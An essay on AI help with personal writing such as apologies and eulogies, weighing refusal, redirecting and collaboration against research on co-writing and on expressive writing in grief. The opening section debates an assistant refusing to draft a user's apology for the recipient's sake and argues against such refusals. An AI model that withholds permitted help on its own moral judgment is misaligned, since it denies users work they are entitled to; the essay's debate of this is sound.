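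Kia has a stake in how Jamie apologizes, so the argument from duty might seem to support more pressure than the others. An assistant that withholds the apology for Kia's sake isn't strictly being paternalistic, because it isn't acting for Jamie's own good. The main objection is that Jamie's duty to Kia gives the assistant no authority to enforce it. Battisti's account supports this objection. Kia is the one who can complain about an inauthentic apology, and Battisti cites the philosopher Stephen Darwall's view that moral obligations presuppose relations of authority and accountability between people. Kia can hold Jamie to the duty or let it go, but the assistant isn't a party to their relationship.

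Defenders of refusal can reply that declining to help is different from enforcing a duty. If Jamie asked a friend to write the apology, the friend could say no without claiming any power over Jamie, and Battisti notes that friends sometimes think such help is wrong. But a friend may know both of them. The assistant has only Jamie's account, and because the duty depends on what this couple expect of each other, it can't tell whether Jamie has that duty. Kia may have said last week that she would rather get a clear message written with ChatGPT than another two days of silence. A company that built the refusal into its product would also apply it to every couple who used it, which is more like making a rule than like a friend saying no. An assistant can still mention that Kia might prefer Jamie's own words, which Jamie may not have considered, and let Jamie decide what to send.

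## The case for writing it together

People who favor collaborating think that writing a eulogy involves several jobs. They think the daughter can hand some of them to the assistant and lose very little, but that she has to do others herself to get much out of them. People who argue for complying or for redirecting tend to treat the eulogy as one job, which either she or the assistant does.

Researchers have divided writing this way for decades. In 1981, Linda Flower and John Hayes described four processes: planning what to say, translating the plan into sentences, reviewing the result, and monitoring, or deciding when to move from one to another. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, asked 15 writers which of these they would let AI take over. The writers mostly kept whatever they saw as their main contribution, which could change with the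 text. One novelist wouldn't give up the sentences of a story but would happily delegate most of the write-up of a research paper. Writers also delegated more when time was short and less when the text mattered to them. The daughter has very little time and the speech matters a great deal, so she might want to delegate a lot or very little.

### From remembering to reading aloud

Work on a eulogy starts with remembering and ends with speaking, so it needs to be divided into finer steps: recalling, selecting, working out what one feels, finding words, arranging, polishing and delivering.

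An assistant can't recall her mother for her, because it never met her mother, but it can help her remember. *Eulogy-Good Words*, a chapter in a University of Arkansas textbook, lists small questions for this, such as what smells bring the person to mind and how others used to "get them wrong." An assistant that doesn't ask such questions has to make things up. Funeral Basics, a funeral advice website, warns that a father who merely loved golf may be described as having won tournaments.

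*Selecting* means choosing what the speech is about. *Writing a Eulogy*, from the Texas A&M University Writing Center, recommends picking one quality and supporting it with specific memories. Its example is John Cleese's eulogy for fellow comedian Graham Chapman, who once arrived to speak at Oxford dressed as a carrot and smiled in silence for twenty minutes. An assistant can point out that three of the daughter's stories show the same trait and ask which one she would hate to lose. If the assistant chooses alone, it may choose something safe, as ChatGPT seems to have done in the obituary for Jeff Fargo's mother.

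An experiment with fiction suggests that a person's choices at the planning stage still shape the result when AI does the rest. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories along chains of six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. AI handled every stage in some chains, and in others a person took over one role. When a person did the planning, judges found the stories about as creative as the all-AI ones, and the stories differed more from one another. People added much less variety when they took over the drafting or reviewing, and when they took over the revising, they added variety but lowered the ratings. These participants were inventing stories, so the findings may not apply to a daughter writing from real memories, but her memories do give her material that a model couldn't predict.

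*Working out what one feels* is central to an apology but matters less in a eulogy. *How To Write a Eulogy*, from the funeral company Dignity Memorial, says the speech is not a chance to air a grievance or "make sense of a loss," and the Emily Post Institute's *Giving a Eulogy* says its subject is usually the dead person's best qualities, not the speaker's feelings. If the daughter is angry with her mother, she may well discover it while writing on Wednesday night, but Thursday's speech is a poor place to deal with that anger.

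*Finding words* is the step an assistant does fastest, and people disagree about what the writer may lose by handing it over. Dignity therapy, a short treatment for seriously ill people, shows that someone can hand over all the writing and still keep much of their own wording. In *Effects of dignity therapy on psychological distress and wellbeing*, a trained therapist spent about an hour asking each patient about their life and what they wanted their family to know. The team recorded the conversation, transcribed it word for word and edited it into a readable document. In *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Preliminary Efficacy of Dignity Therapy*, a trial with people in the early stages of dementia, the therapist then read the draft aloud so that the patient could correct and approve it. The daughter could do much the same by talking into her phone and asking the assistant to tidy the transcript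 without adding to it. If the assistant writes the sentences instead, they may be better, but she loses the chance to search for a more accurate word than "generous."

The writer gives up less when AI arranges her material. *Origin Stories and Final Words* is an essay by a woman whose husband, Peter, died after 23 years of marriage. She had an opening line ("Every couple has an origin story") and many scattered details, including the orange and magenta sweater he wore when they met and his habit of getting up at 4:45 to make breakfast. AI sorted the details into a structure, and she wrote the sentences. The order affects the meaning somewhat, since a speech that ends in the hospital differs from one that ends at breakfast, but a writer can see the order at a glance and change it.

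*Polishing* is nearly as safe. Correcting a misspelled surname doesn't make the writing any less hers, but polishing can go too far. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), people edited AI drafts, and some of the edits that brought the text closer to a person's own style added odd punctuation and apparent typos, which a thorough proofreader would have removed.

For *delivering*, the assistant can set the speech in large type, mark places to breathe and prepare a version half as long in case she can't get through it. The mourners wouldn't hear from her if a synthetic voice read it instead. Some useful help doesn't involve the text. In *Finding the Right Way to Say Goodbye* (2026), George Kiser describes giving his father's eulogy. Before he spoke, he picked out people on both sides of the room who were interested but not upset, and he looked straight at them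 whenever he felt himself losing his composure.

Dividing writing into steps doesn't determine which steps a person should hand off. Peter's widow wrote her own sentences and handed off the structure, while Fargo supplied the memories and handed off the sentences. Both could say they had kept the part that mattered. An assistant that always drafts, or always leaves the wording to the user, will give one of them the wrong kind of help.

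### Wording a feeling or finding it

*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026), a study of romantic messages, gives the fullest account of why people hand over the wording. It distinguishes *feeling labor*, the inner work of having and living with an emotion, from *articulation labor*, the work of putting that emotion into language another person can take in. Wang and Luppi argue that only articulation labor is easy to delegate, because nobody can feel remorse on someone else's behalf.

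Wang and Luppi collected 131 public items from 2023 to 2026: 55 Reddit posts, 41 videos, and 35 essays and news stories. People who had used AI made 62 of them, and partners on the receiving end made 26. The rest were commentary, satire and advertising. The researchers read everything closely, labeled what they found and grouped the labels into three themes.

The first theme is why people used AI. Most users said it helped them express a feeling they already had. One knew they were sorry but couldn't find a way to say it "that didn't come off as defensive."

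People asked a chatbot whether a message sounded cold before they sent it, and pasted in a partner's texts to ask what the partner had meant. The messages they wrote this way tended to be smoother and sound more like therapy, and one recipient complained that the long emotional ones had begun to sound identical.

The third is the effect on the relationship. Many users thought a message was authentic if they meant it, but others thought that finding the words was part of meaning it. When the sender doesn't mention the AI's help, Wang and Luppi call the result a *covert triad*, a relationship that seems to involve two people but includes a third party that only one of them knows about. The help can also be open, as it was for a couple who kept arguing about chores and had ChatGPT's voice mode "translate" each of them to the other.

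A smaller group of users didn't yet know what they felt. One couldn't tell "whether I was angry or just hurt" until ChatGPT asked something back. These users need different help from the translator's. Someone who knows what they feel can judge a suggested sentence against it, but someone who doesn't may adopt the first plausible one. Wang and Luppi grant that words which help someone recognize a feeling can also color it. So if the daughter types that she doesn't even know whether she is sad, an assistant that drafts a line calling her heartbroken has answered for her, and asking her a question would do less harm.

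The study can't show how common either use is. Wang and Luppi searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me," so their sample probably overrepresents secrecy and conflict, and they had only people's own accounts of why they used AI. Their distinction doesn't depend on how common each use is, and it applies to grief at least as well as to romance.

### Two questions and a rough draft

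Suppose the daughter sends her one-sentence request on Tuesday. A collaborating assistant might answer: "I'm so sorry about your mother. What's one thing she always did or said that people on Thursday would recognize? A few words is plenty. If you'd rather I just write it, I can draft something now."

The assistant asks about her mother because the speech is about her mother, and because a question about her own feelings might be more than she can face. It asks for a habit or a saying because "What was she like?" would probably get "kind" or "generous." It asks only one question because, although the Arkansas textbook's list of fifteen works well for someone with a free evening and a notebook, a list that long looks like homework in a chat window.

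The daughter types back, in lowercase, that her mother gave everything away. If you said you liked her scarf, you went home with it, but she got so mad if you thanked her. The assistant asks, "What would she say when someone thanked her?"

This follows up the oddest thing in her answer instead of moving on to childhood or career. Dignity therapists work in a similar way. According to *Assessing the feasibility, acceptability and potential effectiveness of Dignity Therapy*, patients see the questions beforehand, but the therapist follows their cues and helps them with order and detail. The daughter answers: "oh stop it, it was only sitting in the closet. she said that about a winter coat. it was brand new. Ana's still got it." The assistant now has enough for a start:

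> If you said you liked my mother's scarf, you went home with it. But she got so mad if you thanked her. "Oh, stop it," she'd say. "It was only sitting in the closet." She said that about a winter coat. It was brand new. Ana's still got it.
>
> *(Something she gave you, or gave someone else in the room.)*
>
> *(How you'd like to end. One sentence is enough.)*

Everything in the draft came from her, so there is little to check. The draft also leaves out a line that a chatbot would be very likely to add, something like "So today, Mom, we finally get to thank you." She hasn't said this, and by adding it the assistant would decide for her what the whole speech is about, even though it might be a fine ending. She may arrive at the line herself while filling the last gap, and the assistant can suggest it if she asks for ideas.

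The passage takes less than half a minute to read aloud. The Emily Post Institute recommends speaking for at least two minutes and no more than eight to ten, so about five passages of this length would make an acceptable speech, and she can stop there if that is all she can manage.

Most published advice recommends the same ingredients as the dialogue but in a different order. Funeral Basics tells people to send a detailed prompt, get a complete eulogy, check it for invented facts and then rewrite it in their own words. This is quicker for people who already have plenty of details, but it leaves the hardest job, rewriting smooth prose in their own voice, until the end, when they are most tired. Funeralwise's *Writing Eulogies* starts with family and friends telling stories, which is earlier than any chatbot can start. An assistant can at least suggest that she call the aunt who knows about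 the coat.

Peter's widow published a eulogy prompt for others to copy, which includes a place to list topics the speaker does *not* want included. The dialogue lacks this step. The Emily Post Institute likewise tells speakers to ask the family what to leave out. The assistant can raise this once there is a draft. The institute also says that someone who knew the dead person well should read the speech or hear it read, which her brother should do rather than the software.

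### Three objections

Even two questions may be too many for someone who hasn't slept. Peter's widow wrote that her "mind stopped behaving like a mind." *The Impact of Suicide Bereavement on Educational and Occupational Functioning*, a study of 460 adults, found that problems with concentration and motivation were common and, to the researchers' surprise, more prominent than emotional ones. A 21-year-old man described staring at the same page until the day was over.

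The usual reply is that answering short questions is less work than fixing five hundred generic words, and some evidence suggests people don't mind being asked. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation. That half rated the extra effort at only 2.8 on a seven-point scale and were more satisfied than those who got no questions.

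They also checked less, spending an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, against 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, against 46%, and when the researchers had planted a mistake, they accepted 52%, against 39%. People who had answered questions were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the answer that the questions had covered than in a part they hadn't. The daughter might therefore be least likely to notice an error in the paragraph about the scarf, because she has just talked about it. This is a good reason to build the draft from her own phrases and to have somebody else read it. The low effort score is weaker support, since choosing between two options for a lock is much easier than remembering one's mother two days after her death.

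Another objection is that collaborating by default can amount to redirecting. If the assistant keeps asking questions without producing a draft, the daughter is doing a writing exercise she never agreed to. The widow's prompt does tell the AI to wait for answers before drafting, but she wrote that instruction herself. An assistant that makes everyone wait should ask only for what the speech needs. "What would she say when someone thanked her?" meets that standard, but "What do you wish you had told her?" may not, unless the daughter has said she wants that in the speech. If she says "Just write it," the assistant should also draft the speech at once, without asking anything more or hinting at disappointment.

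The best-supported objection is that a fluent draft replaces the person's own words. Baumler and colleagues had 81 people plan personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies, then write some of them alone and edit AI drafts of about 150 words for the others. Editing moved the drafts toward each person's own style, as measured by software, but the results were still closer to the AI's. Yet participants rated the edited texts as sounding just as much like them as the texts they had written alone, and 58 said they would prefer to work this way in future, while 20 would rather write without AI.

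If the daughter thinks the speech sounds like her, it isn't obvious that software should overrule her. But her family knows her voice too, and Baumler and colleagues didn't test readers. Their participants also used made-up details for texts they would never send, so they had less reason to be fussy.

A draft can replace a writer's ideas as well as their style. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people about replays of their writing sessions and analyzed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Participants wrote opinions about social media while a deliberately slanted AI offered to continue their sentences, usually after a two-second pause. They often read the suggestion before finishing their own thought and then built on the suggestion, yet they felt fully in control because they could always edit. A complete eulogy could have the same effect on a larger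 scale if the daughter reads it before she has remembered anything herself.

The order of thinking and using AI seems to matter. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments on health topics, such as why urine doesn't help a jellyfish sting. Those who had to think of three ideas before they could use AI ended up with more ideas than those who had it from the start, and their ideas were less like the AI's. They also took about two minutes longer. None of these experiments was about mourning, but the daughter could probably spare two minutes.

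### A short draft with one invitation

The assistant can meet all three objections by putting the question and a draft in the same message. It can say that it is sorry, then add, "If anything she always did or said comes to mind, you can send it however it comes out and I'll build the speech around it. Here's a plain start in the meantime, or I can write a full version now."

> Thank you for coming. I'm *(your name)*, and *(her name)* was my mother. I can't fit her whole life into a few minutes, so I'll tell you one thing about her.
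>
> *(The one thing.)*
>
> Thank you for being here with us.

She doesn't have to answer anything to get this. The invitation comes first so that she can think of the scarf before she reads the assistant's sentences, and the draft is plain enough that her own will stand out. Its obvious weakness is that it isn't a speech without the one thing she would add. If she can't think of anything, or doesn't want to, the full version would help her more, and the assistant should write it.

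When and how much the assistant should ask depends on the kind of text. For an apology, it should ask before drafting anything, because a ready-made "I'm sorry I hurt you" lets a person skip the hardest part. A condolence note needs at most one memory, and the assistant can write a usable note while asking for it. For a death notice, it should ask only for the facts.

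## Does writing help people who are grieving?

Advice to write about a death often rests on the belief that grief is a kind of work, and that people who avoid the work suffer later. If this were true, an assistant that wrote the daughter's eulogy might deprive her of something she needs in order to recover. Psychologists have tested the belief by following bereaved people for months or years, and by asking some, but not others, to write.

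### What theories of grief predict

The belief that mourners have to face their loss goes back to Sigmund Freud's essay "Mourning and Melancholia" (1917). Freud thought that mourners go over their memories of the dead person and gradually withdraw their attachment, a slow and painful process he called the work of mourning. Afterwards they have the energy for new relationships. John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who developed attachment theory, described four stages of grief (numbness, yearning and protest, despair, and reorganization) and agreed that mourners have to endure their pining and anger before they can accept a death. On this older view, a daughter who doesn't want to write about her late mother may be avoiding something she has to face, and encouraging her to write might help, though she could also face it without writing.

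In the 1980s, the psychologists Camille Wortman and Roxane Silver began checking common beliefs about grief against the available studies. *Beyond the Myths of Coping with Loss*, by Wortman and Boerner, lists five: mourners will be very distressed, and have a problem if they aren't; they feel no positive emotions; they must work through their feelings; they must break their attachment to the dead person; and they will be back to normal within a year or two. The early studies were too weak to settle every point, but Wortman and Silver found so little support for these beliefs that they called them myths. A mourner who is calm and would rather not write therefore isn't necessarily in denial.

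George Bonanno, a psychologist at Columbia University, has done much of the research on how bereaved people fare over time. Most are resilient and keep functioning with little disruption, while about 10% to 15% stay very distressed for several years or longer (Diminich and Bonanno, 2014). Another 15% to 35% have symptoms at first and then recover (Coifman and Bonanno, 2010). Bonanno predicts that people do best when they restrain painful emotions and let themselves feel pleasant ones, which is nearly the opposite of Freud's advice. The daughter will therefore probably recover whether or not she writes anything, and most likely without treatment.

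Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut offer a compromise, the *dual process model*, in which mourners alternate between *loss-oriented* coping, such as looking at photographs and crying, and *restoration-oriented* coping, such as learning to do the jobs the dead person used to do. Doing only one for too long has drawbacks. If the daughter would rather sort out her mother's bills than write about her, she may be taking a useful break from the loss. Under the model, there is more cause for concern if she still can't bear to think about her mother months later.

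Other researchers reject Freud's idea that mourners need to let go. They argue that people normally keep up a relationship with the dead, and call this *continuing bonds*. A woman whose mother has died could do this by writing to her, cooking her recipes or wearing her scarf.

Robert Neimeyer's theory of *meaning reconstruction* is the most favorable to writing. He thinks a major loss can break up the story people tell about their lives, and that grieving involves building a new story that connects past and future. *Prolonged grief symptomatology following violent loss* (Milman, Neimeyer and colleagues, 2018) found that violent deaths led to more severe grief partly because they made it harder to find meaning in the loss. Writing a eulogy could help with this, since it means deciding what a life was about. But people also make sense of a death by talking or praying, and after a peaceful death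 in old age there may be little to make sense of.

Some evidence suggests that avoidance does harm after traumatic deaths. *Avoidant and Approach-Oriented Coping Strategies, Meaning Making, and Mental Health* (2025) followed people who had lost someone to suicide or a drug overdose. Those who coped through denial, distraction and giving up had more severe grief later, and those who sought support and tackled their problems had less. About half of the participants still had clinical levels of symptoms two years after the death, so they were much more troubled than most mourners. The coping that seemed to help them was also much broader than writing.

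### Pennebaker's experiment

Most research on writing and health uses expressive writing, a procedure that the psychologist James Pennebaker developed in the 1980s. Participants write for 15 to 20 minutes on three to five occasions about the most upsetting experience of their lives, or about one that the researcher names. The instructions tell them to "really let go" and explore their deepest thoughts and feelings, without worrying about grammar. Usually nobody comments on what they write. A comparison group usually writes about something trivial, such as the furniture in their room.

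In the early experiments, people who wrote about traumas later visited the doctor less often than people who wrote about trivial topics, and some showed better immune responses, as Stroebe, Stroebe and colleagues recount in *Does disclosure of emotions facilitate recovery from bereavement?* (2002). Pennebaker's original explanation was that hiding an upsetting experience is stressful and disclosing it brings relief. Other psychologists have suggested that writing turns scattered memories into a coherent story, or that repeatedly returning to a painful memory makes it less frightening, as happens in treatment for phobias.

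None of these explanations is well established. If relief from secrecy were the cause, people should gain most by writing about things they have never told anyone. One experiment found no difference between writing about secret traumas and writing about ones people had already discussed, but it was a poor test because neither helped in that comparison. *Lessons from writing sessions* (Unterhitzenberger and Rosner, 2014) cites other studies in which writing about positive topics worked just as well, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation that depends on confronting pain.

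The secrecy explanation also gives little reason to expect writing to help the daughter much. A mother's death is seldom a secret, and she has probably already told the story several times. Stroebe and colleagues raised this as a reason writing might help mourners less than it helps people with a hidden trauma.

### What a small effect means

In 2006, the psychologist Joanne Frattaroli pooled 146 randomized studies of expressive writing. The average benefit across all outcomes was a correlation of 0.075, or about 0.15 standard deviations. Guo's 2023 meta-analysis of 31 experiments on depression, anxiety and stress found an effect size of 0.12. Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress* lists four reviews that found a benefit and two, from 2005 and 2018, that found no psychological improvement.

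To see what 0.15 means, suppose the well-being scores of writers and non-writers form two bell curves of the same width, with the writers' average 0.15 standard deviations higher. Pick one person at random from each group. Because both people's scores vary, the gap between them varies more than either score does, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The chance that the writer is the one doing better is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below 0.15 ÷ 1.41, or 0.106:

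> Chance that the writer does better = Φ(0.15 ÷ √2) = Φ(0.106) ≈ 0.54

Φ is the function that gives this share. A randomly chosen writer therefore does better than a randomly chosen non-writer about 54 times in 100. If writing had no effect, the figure would be 50.

An effect this small can still be worthwhile, because an hour of private writing is a small commitment. But one person could hardly tell whether the writing had helped, and such a small benefit is a poor reason for an assistant to withhold a speech that someone needs in two days.

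Small effects are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding an effect of 0.15, a trial needs about 700 people in each group. Most trials with bereaved people have had between 15 and 50 in each. When these trials find no difference, a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

### Private writing after a death

Stroebe and colleagues first studied talking, surveying 128 widowed people four times between four months and about two years after the death. They asked how much people had shared their feelings and how distressed they were. Those who talked more did not become less distressed later. The only link over time was that people who were more distressed at four months talked more at eleven months.

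The team then tested writing with another group of widowed people, four to eight months after the death, and got complete before-and-after results from 119 of them. For seven days, some wrote for 10 to 30 minutes about their feelings that day, some about practical problems the death had caused, and some about both. Two comparison groups didn't write. Over the next six months, intrusive thoughts, avoidance and visits to the doctor declined about as much in the people who hadn't written as in those who had. General distress hardly changed in any group.

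The researchers also looked separately at people whose partners had died suddenly, people who had seldom talked about the death, and people who still badly wanted to, but found no clear benefit from writing for any of these groups. The one hint of a benefit was that, among people with a strong wish to talk, those who didn't write got slightly worse, while those who wrote didn't seem to. By the end, though, the writers were not significantly better off. Stroebe and colleagues concluded that people with uncomplicated grief have to cope "in their own time and their own way."

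The study had only about two dozen people in each group, and one of the two comparison groups was not randomly assigned. But smaller trials with students had mostly found similar results. Range, Kovac and Marion (2000), in *Does writing about the bereavement lessen grief following sudden, unintentional death?*, recruited 64 students who had lost someone to an accident or a homicide. For four days, half wrote about the death and half about something trivial. Both groups improved, and neither improved more than the other. Kovac and Range (2000), in *Writing Projects*, studied 40 students who had lost someone to suicide. Six weeks later, those who had written about the death had less of the grief specific to suicide, such as feeling rejected by the person who died, but they did no better on the other measures.

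One possible reason for these results is that the instructions were too open. In *Effects of directed written disclosure on grief and distress symptoms* (Lichtenthal and Cruess, 2010), 68 bereaved students had three 20-minute sessions in one week. Some wrote freely about their feelings, some tried to make sense of the death, some looked for something good that had come of it, and a comparison group did none of these. Three months later, the writing groups had fewer symptoms of prolonged grief, depression and posttraumatic stress than the comparison group, and those who had looked for something good seemed to do best.

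This is the most encouraging result for short, private writing, but it comes from about 17 people per group. It also doesn't fully apply to eulogies. The daughter would be looking for good in her mother, which is different from looking for good that has come of her mother's death. She might be offended if asked to do the latter on Tuesday.

A larger trial with similar prompts found no benefit, though participants wrote before their relative died. Najafi Ghezeljeh, Seyedfatemi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of family-based dignity intervention and expressive writing on anticipatory grief*, studied 200 people in Tehran who were caring for a dying relative with cancer. One of four groups of 50 wrote for 20 minutes three times in a week about their feelings, how they saw the situation, any benefits they had found, and the future. Two weeks later, their grief had not fallen significantly more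 than the comparison group's.

In another group in the same trial, a nurse instead interviewed each caregiver for 60 to 90 minutes about their life with the patient and turned the conversation into a written narrative, as in dignity therapy. Grief in this group fell by about 8 points on a scale from 13 to 65, compared with less than 2 points in the comparison group. This suggests that collaborating can help, since the caregivers supplied the memories and somebody else did the writing, but the result may be partly due to chance. The last group had the same interview and also wrote, and they showed no significant benefit. It is hard to see why adding an hour of writing would cancel out a helpful interview. The nurse's company may also account for much of the improvement.

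### When writing makes people feel worse

Some participants feel worse after expressive writing, at least for a while. Unterhitzenberger and Rosner studied 69 Rwandan orphans aged 14 to 18, most of whom had lost a parent to murder, typically in the 1994 genocide. On three Thursdays, one group wrote for half an hour about their deepest feelings about the loss, another wrote about a hobby, and a third didn't write. A week after the last session, depression scores had fallen from 15.7 to 12.1 among those who didn't write. Among those who wrote about the loss, they had risen from 18.8 to 20.6, though this could be due to chance. Grief scores fell in the other two groups but didn't fall significantly in the group that wrote about the loss. That group happened to start with more severe grief, which makes the comparison less fair.

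*School-based psychosocial interventions for refugee and conflict-affected adolescents in Middle Eastern countries* (Alansari, Salim and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer rise in a trial with 124 adolescents in Gaza. The trial tested Writing for Recovery, a program of two 15-minute sessions a day for three days. Depression rose significantly in the short term, then fell back to about where it had been. These teenagers had lived through war, and not all of them were bereaved.

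The same program seemed to help 61 bereaved Afghan refugees in Iran, who were about the same age and whose grief symptoms fell significantly. The program starts with free writing about the loss, then moves on to giving advice and thinking about the future. Alansari and colleagues judged the Gaza trial to have a high risk of bias and had some concerns about the Afghan one, so neither reliably shows what effect the program has.

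Adults can react badly too. *Therapeutic Writing Interventions for Adults With Chronic Pain* (2026) covers three studies of people with rheumatoid arthritis and reports that writing tended to upset them in the short term, without consistent lasting benefit. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals* (2026) reports better results for medical staff, whose symptoms of depression and trauma often improved.

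A bad week soon after the writing matters little in a six-month trial, but the daughter has to speak in front of her mother's friends on Thursday. If writing about her deepest feelings leaves her shaken the night before, it could make the speech harder to give, even if it would have done her some good by spring. This is another reason for the assistant to ask about her mother rather than her grief.

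### Letters to the dead

Therapists often ask mourners to write to the person who died. Mourners can use the letter to say things they never got to say, continue an argument or ask for forgiveness. These letters fit the idea of continuing bonds better than ordinary expressive writing does, because the writer addresses the dead person rather than only writing about the death.

Writing letters to people who have died is a popular grief technique, but it has had little testing. In *Letter-writing to the deceased among family caregivers of individuals living with dementia*, Manevich (2025) notes that several proven treatments for severe grief include such letters, but that nobody has established what the letters contribute or whether they work alone. One promising pilot had only 20 participants, some of whom were grieving a divorce or infertility. Manevich also suggests that AI could tailor the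 instructions or even simulate the dead person's replies, which would be very different from writing a letter without expecting a reply.

*The Effectiveness of Online Thematic Expressive Writing on Prolonged Grief Disorder* (Dababneh, Margraf and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that analyzed results from 116 refugees in Jordan, all with severe grief at least a year after a death. Three groups wrote for 15 to 20 minutes a day for a week, using tasks based on the dual process model. One group wrote about the loss, one about life since the loss, and one about both. All three ended the week with a "Closure Letter of Reconnection" to the dead person. A fourth group did no writing.

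Grief fell in every group, including the one that wrote nothing. On a scale from 1 to 5, it dropped by 0.51 among people who wrote about both the loss and their life since, 0.34 among those who wrote only about life since the loss, 0.27 among those who wrote only about the loss itself, and 0.35 among those who wrote nothing. Chance could easily account for the differences between the groups, and the study ended only a week after the writing did. Dababneh and colleagues emphasize the improvement in the group that wrote about both subjects, which may be worth testing again.

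Lee, Prigerson and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Reminiscence and grief resolution through online journalling*. They had 96 bereaved adults write on a memorial website for at least 20 minutes a day for a week. Participants chose from 44 prompts, many addressed to the dead person, such as "One of my most treasured memories of you is …" Their average grief score, on a scale from 10 to 50, fell from 24.9 to 21.2 after a week and to 19.8 after a month. People who wrote more about the dead person's bad traits tended to have milder grief, both before and after the week of writing.

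The study had no comparison group, so the writing may not have caused the improvement. The passage of time is a less convincing explanation here than in Utrecht, because half of these people had lost someone at least two years earlier. But 41 of the 137 people who started did not finish, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked it. People also tend to sign up for grief studies when they feel bad, and many would feel somewhat better a month later anyway. The problem is common in this field. Ricken, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review of Grief Interventions*, looked at 12 randomized trials of grief therapy. The treated people's grief fell in all 12, but they did better than the comparison group in only seven.

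The finding about bad traits may be useful to someone writing a private letter. A daughter who is angry with her mother can say so there, and the study gives an assistant no reason to steer her toward gratitude. The study doesn't show that expressing anger in writing heals anyone, since people with milder grief may find it easier to admit that the dead had faults.

### Guided writing for prolonged grief

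Results are much better when people with severe, lasting grief do a series of set writing tasks and a therapist replies to what they write. These people usually have, or come close to having, prolonged grief disorder. The World Health Organization's definition requires persistent longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them, along with intense emotional pain. The grief must last at least six months, go well beyond the norms of the person's culture or religion, and seriously impair everyday life. The American Psychiatric Association's manual requires at least a year for adults. About one bereaved person in ten develops the disorder. The daughter can't have it two days after her mother's death.

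Kaiser, Nagl and colleagues (2022), in *Therapist-Assisted Web-Based Intervention for Prolonged Grief Disorder After Cancer Bereavement*, tested a five-week online course with 87 people who had high scores for prolonged grief. Half started at once and half went on a waiting list. Participants wrote twice a week for 45 minutes, and a trained psychologist replied to each piece within a day. The ten tasks had three parts:

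- **Self-confrontation:** Participants described the loss several times, including what they had thought and felt in their bodies, so that they would stop avoiding the memories.
- **Cognitive reappraisal:** They wrote to an imaginary friend who had suffered the same loss, offering the understanding and advice they might not have given themselves.
- **Social sharing:** They wrote to a real person connected with the loss, who could be the dead person or themselves, about what had happened and how they meant to go on. They didn't have to send it.

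The course reduced grief by 0.80 standard deviations compared with the waiting list, which means a random participant would have less grief than a random person on the list about 71 times in 100. Depression, anxiety and posttraumatic stress also improved, but sleep and physical health did not. The researchers excluded people with severe depression or suicidal thoughts, checked participants' moods throughout, and contacted anyone who became more distressed. A chatbot that suggests writing a letter to a dead parent has none of these safeguards unless its developers add them.

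Other online programs have also done well on average. *Web-Based Bereavement Care* (Wagner, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) combined trials with 1,257 participants and found an average effect on grief of 0.54, which means that a person in a program would do better than a person in a comparison group about 65 times in 100. *Effectiveness and Feasibility of Internet-Based Interventions for Grief After Bereavement* (Zuelke, Luppa and colleagues, 2021) found the same effect, but this is weak confirmation because the two reviews used mostly the same trials. The second review also rated the evidence on grief as low in quality and found signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Most of the comparison groups were on waiting lists, so the figure includes whatever people gain from getting attention.

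It is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from writing. All the programs that Wagner and colleagues reviewed used cognitive behavioral therapy, a treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits, and a few relied more on activities than on essays. The most informative trial tested writing without a therapist's replies. Van der Houwen, Schut and colleagues, in *The efficacy of a brief internet intervention for the bereaved* (2010), assigned 460 people who were still very distressed to five writing tasks by email, including a letter to the dead person, and compared them with 297 people on a waiting list. Unterhitzenberger and Rosner count it among the trials in which the writers' grief improved no more than the comparison group's.

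This suggests that set tasks aren't enough without a person who responds, though 52% of the writers dropped out, compared with 10% to 27% in the programs with individual feedback. People may be more likely to finish a piece when they know a psychologist is waiting for it. In the meta-analyses, Wagner and colleagues found that feedback increased the benefit for depression and that extra sessions increased it for grief, but Zuelke and colleagues found no clear effect of either.

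People with prolonged grief may not need to focus on the death to improve, so someone who can't face writing about it has other ways to get help. HealthDay's *Integrative CBT for Prolonged Grief Beats Present-Centered Therapy* reports on a trial in which 212 people received either cognitive behavioral therapy for grief or a therapy that dealt with problems in their current lives. Right after treatment, the grief-focused therapy was ahead by only 0.31 standard deviations. At follow-up, both groups showed large improvements, of 1.64 and 1.38 standard deviations respectively.

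None of this shows that mourners in general need a program. Wagner and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which treatments for prolonged grief had an average effect of 0.53, but programs meant to stop ordinary grief from getting worse had effects of only 0.03 to 0.16. Even at 0.16, a randomly chosen person who took the program would do better than a randomly chosen person who didn't only about 55 times in 100. Most people with ordinary grief were going to recover anyway, so a program could improve little.

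### How far this applies to a eulogy

None of these trials tested eulogies, which differ from expressive writing in several ways that might matter. Expressive writing is private, so people can complain, contradict themselves and make no sense, whereas the daughter will be choosing what her mother's friends should hear. Participants also wrote about their own feelings on several days, while she will write one speech, mostly about someone else. Nobody knows whether expressive writing helps because people say what they have hidden, in which case a eulogy offers less of that benefit, or because they build a coherent story, in which case it might offer more.

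The timing is also different. In the trials that Zuelke and colleagues reviewed, participants had lost someone at least a month earlier, and many had done so years earlier. In the Utrecht diary study, at least four months had passed. Researchers would rarely ask someone to join an experiment two days after a parent died, and few people would agree.

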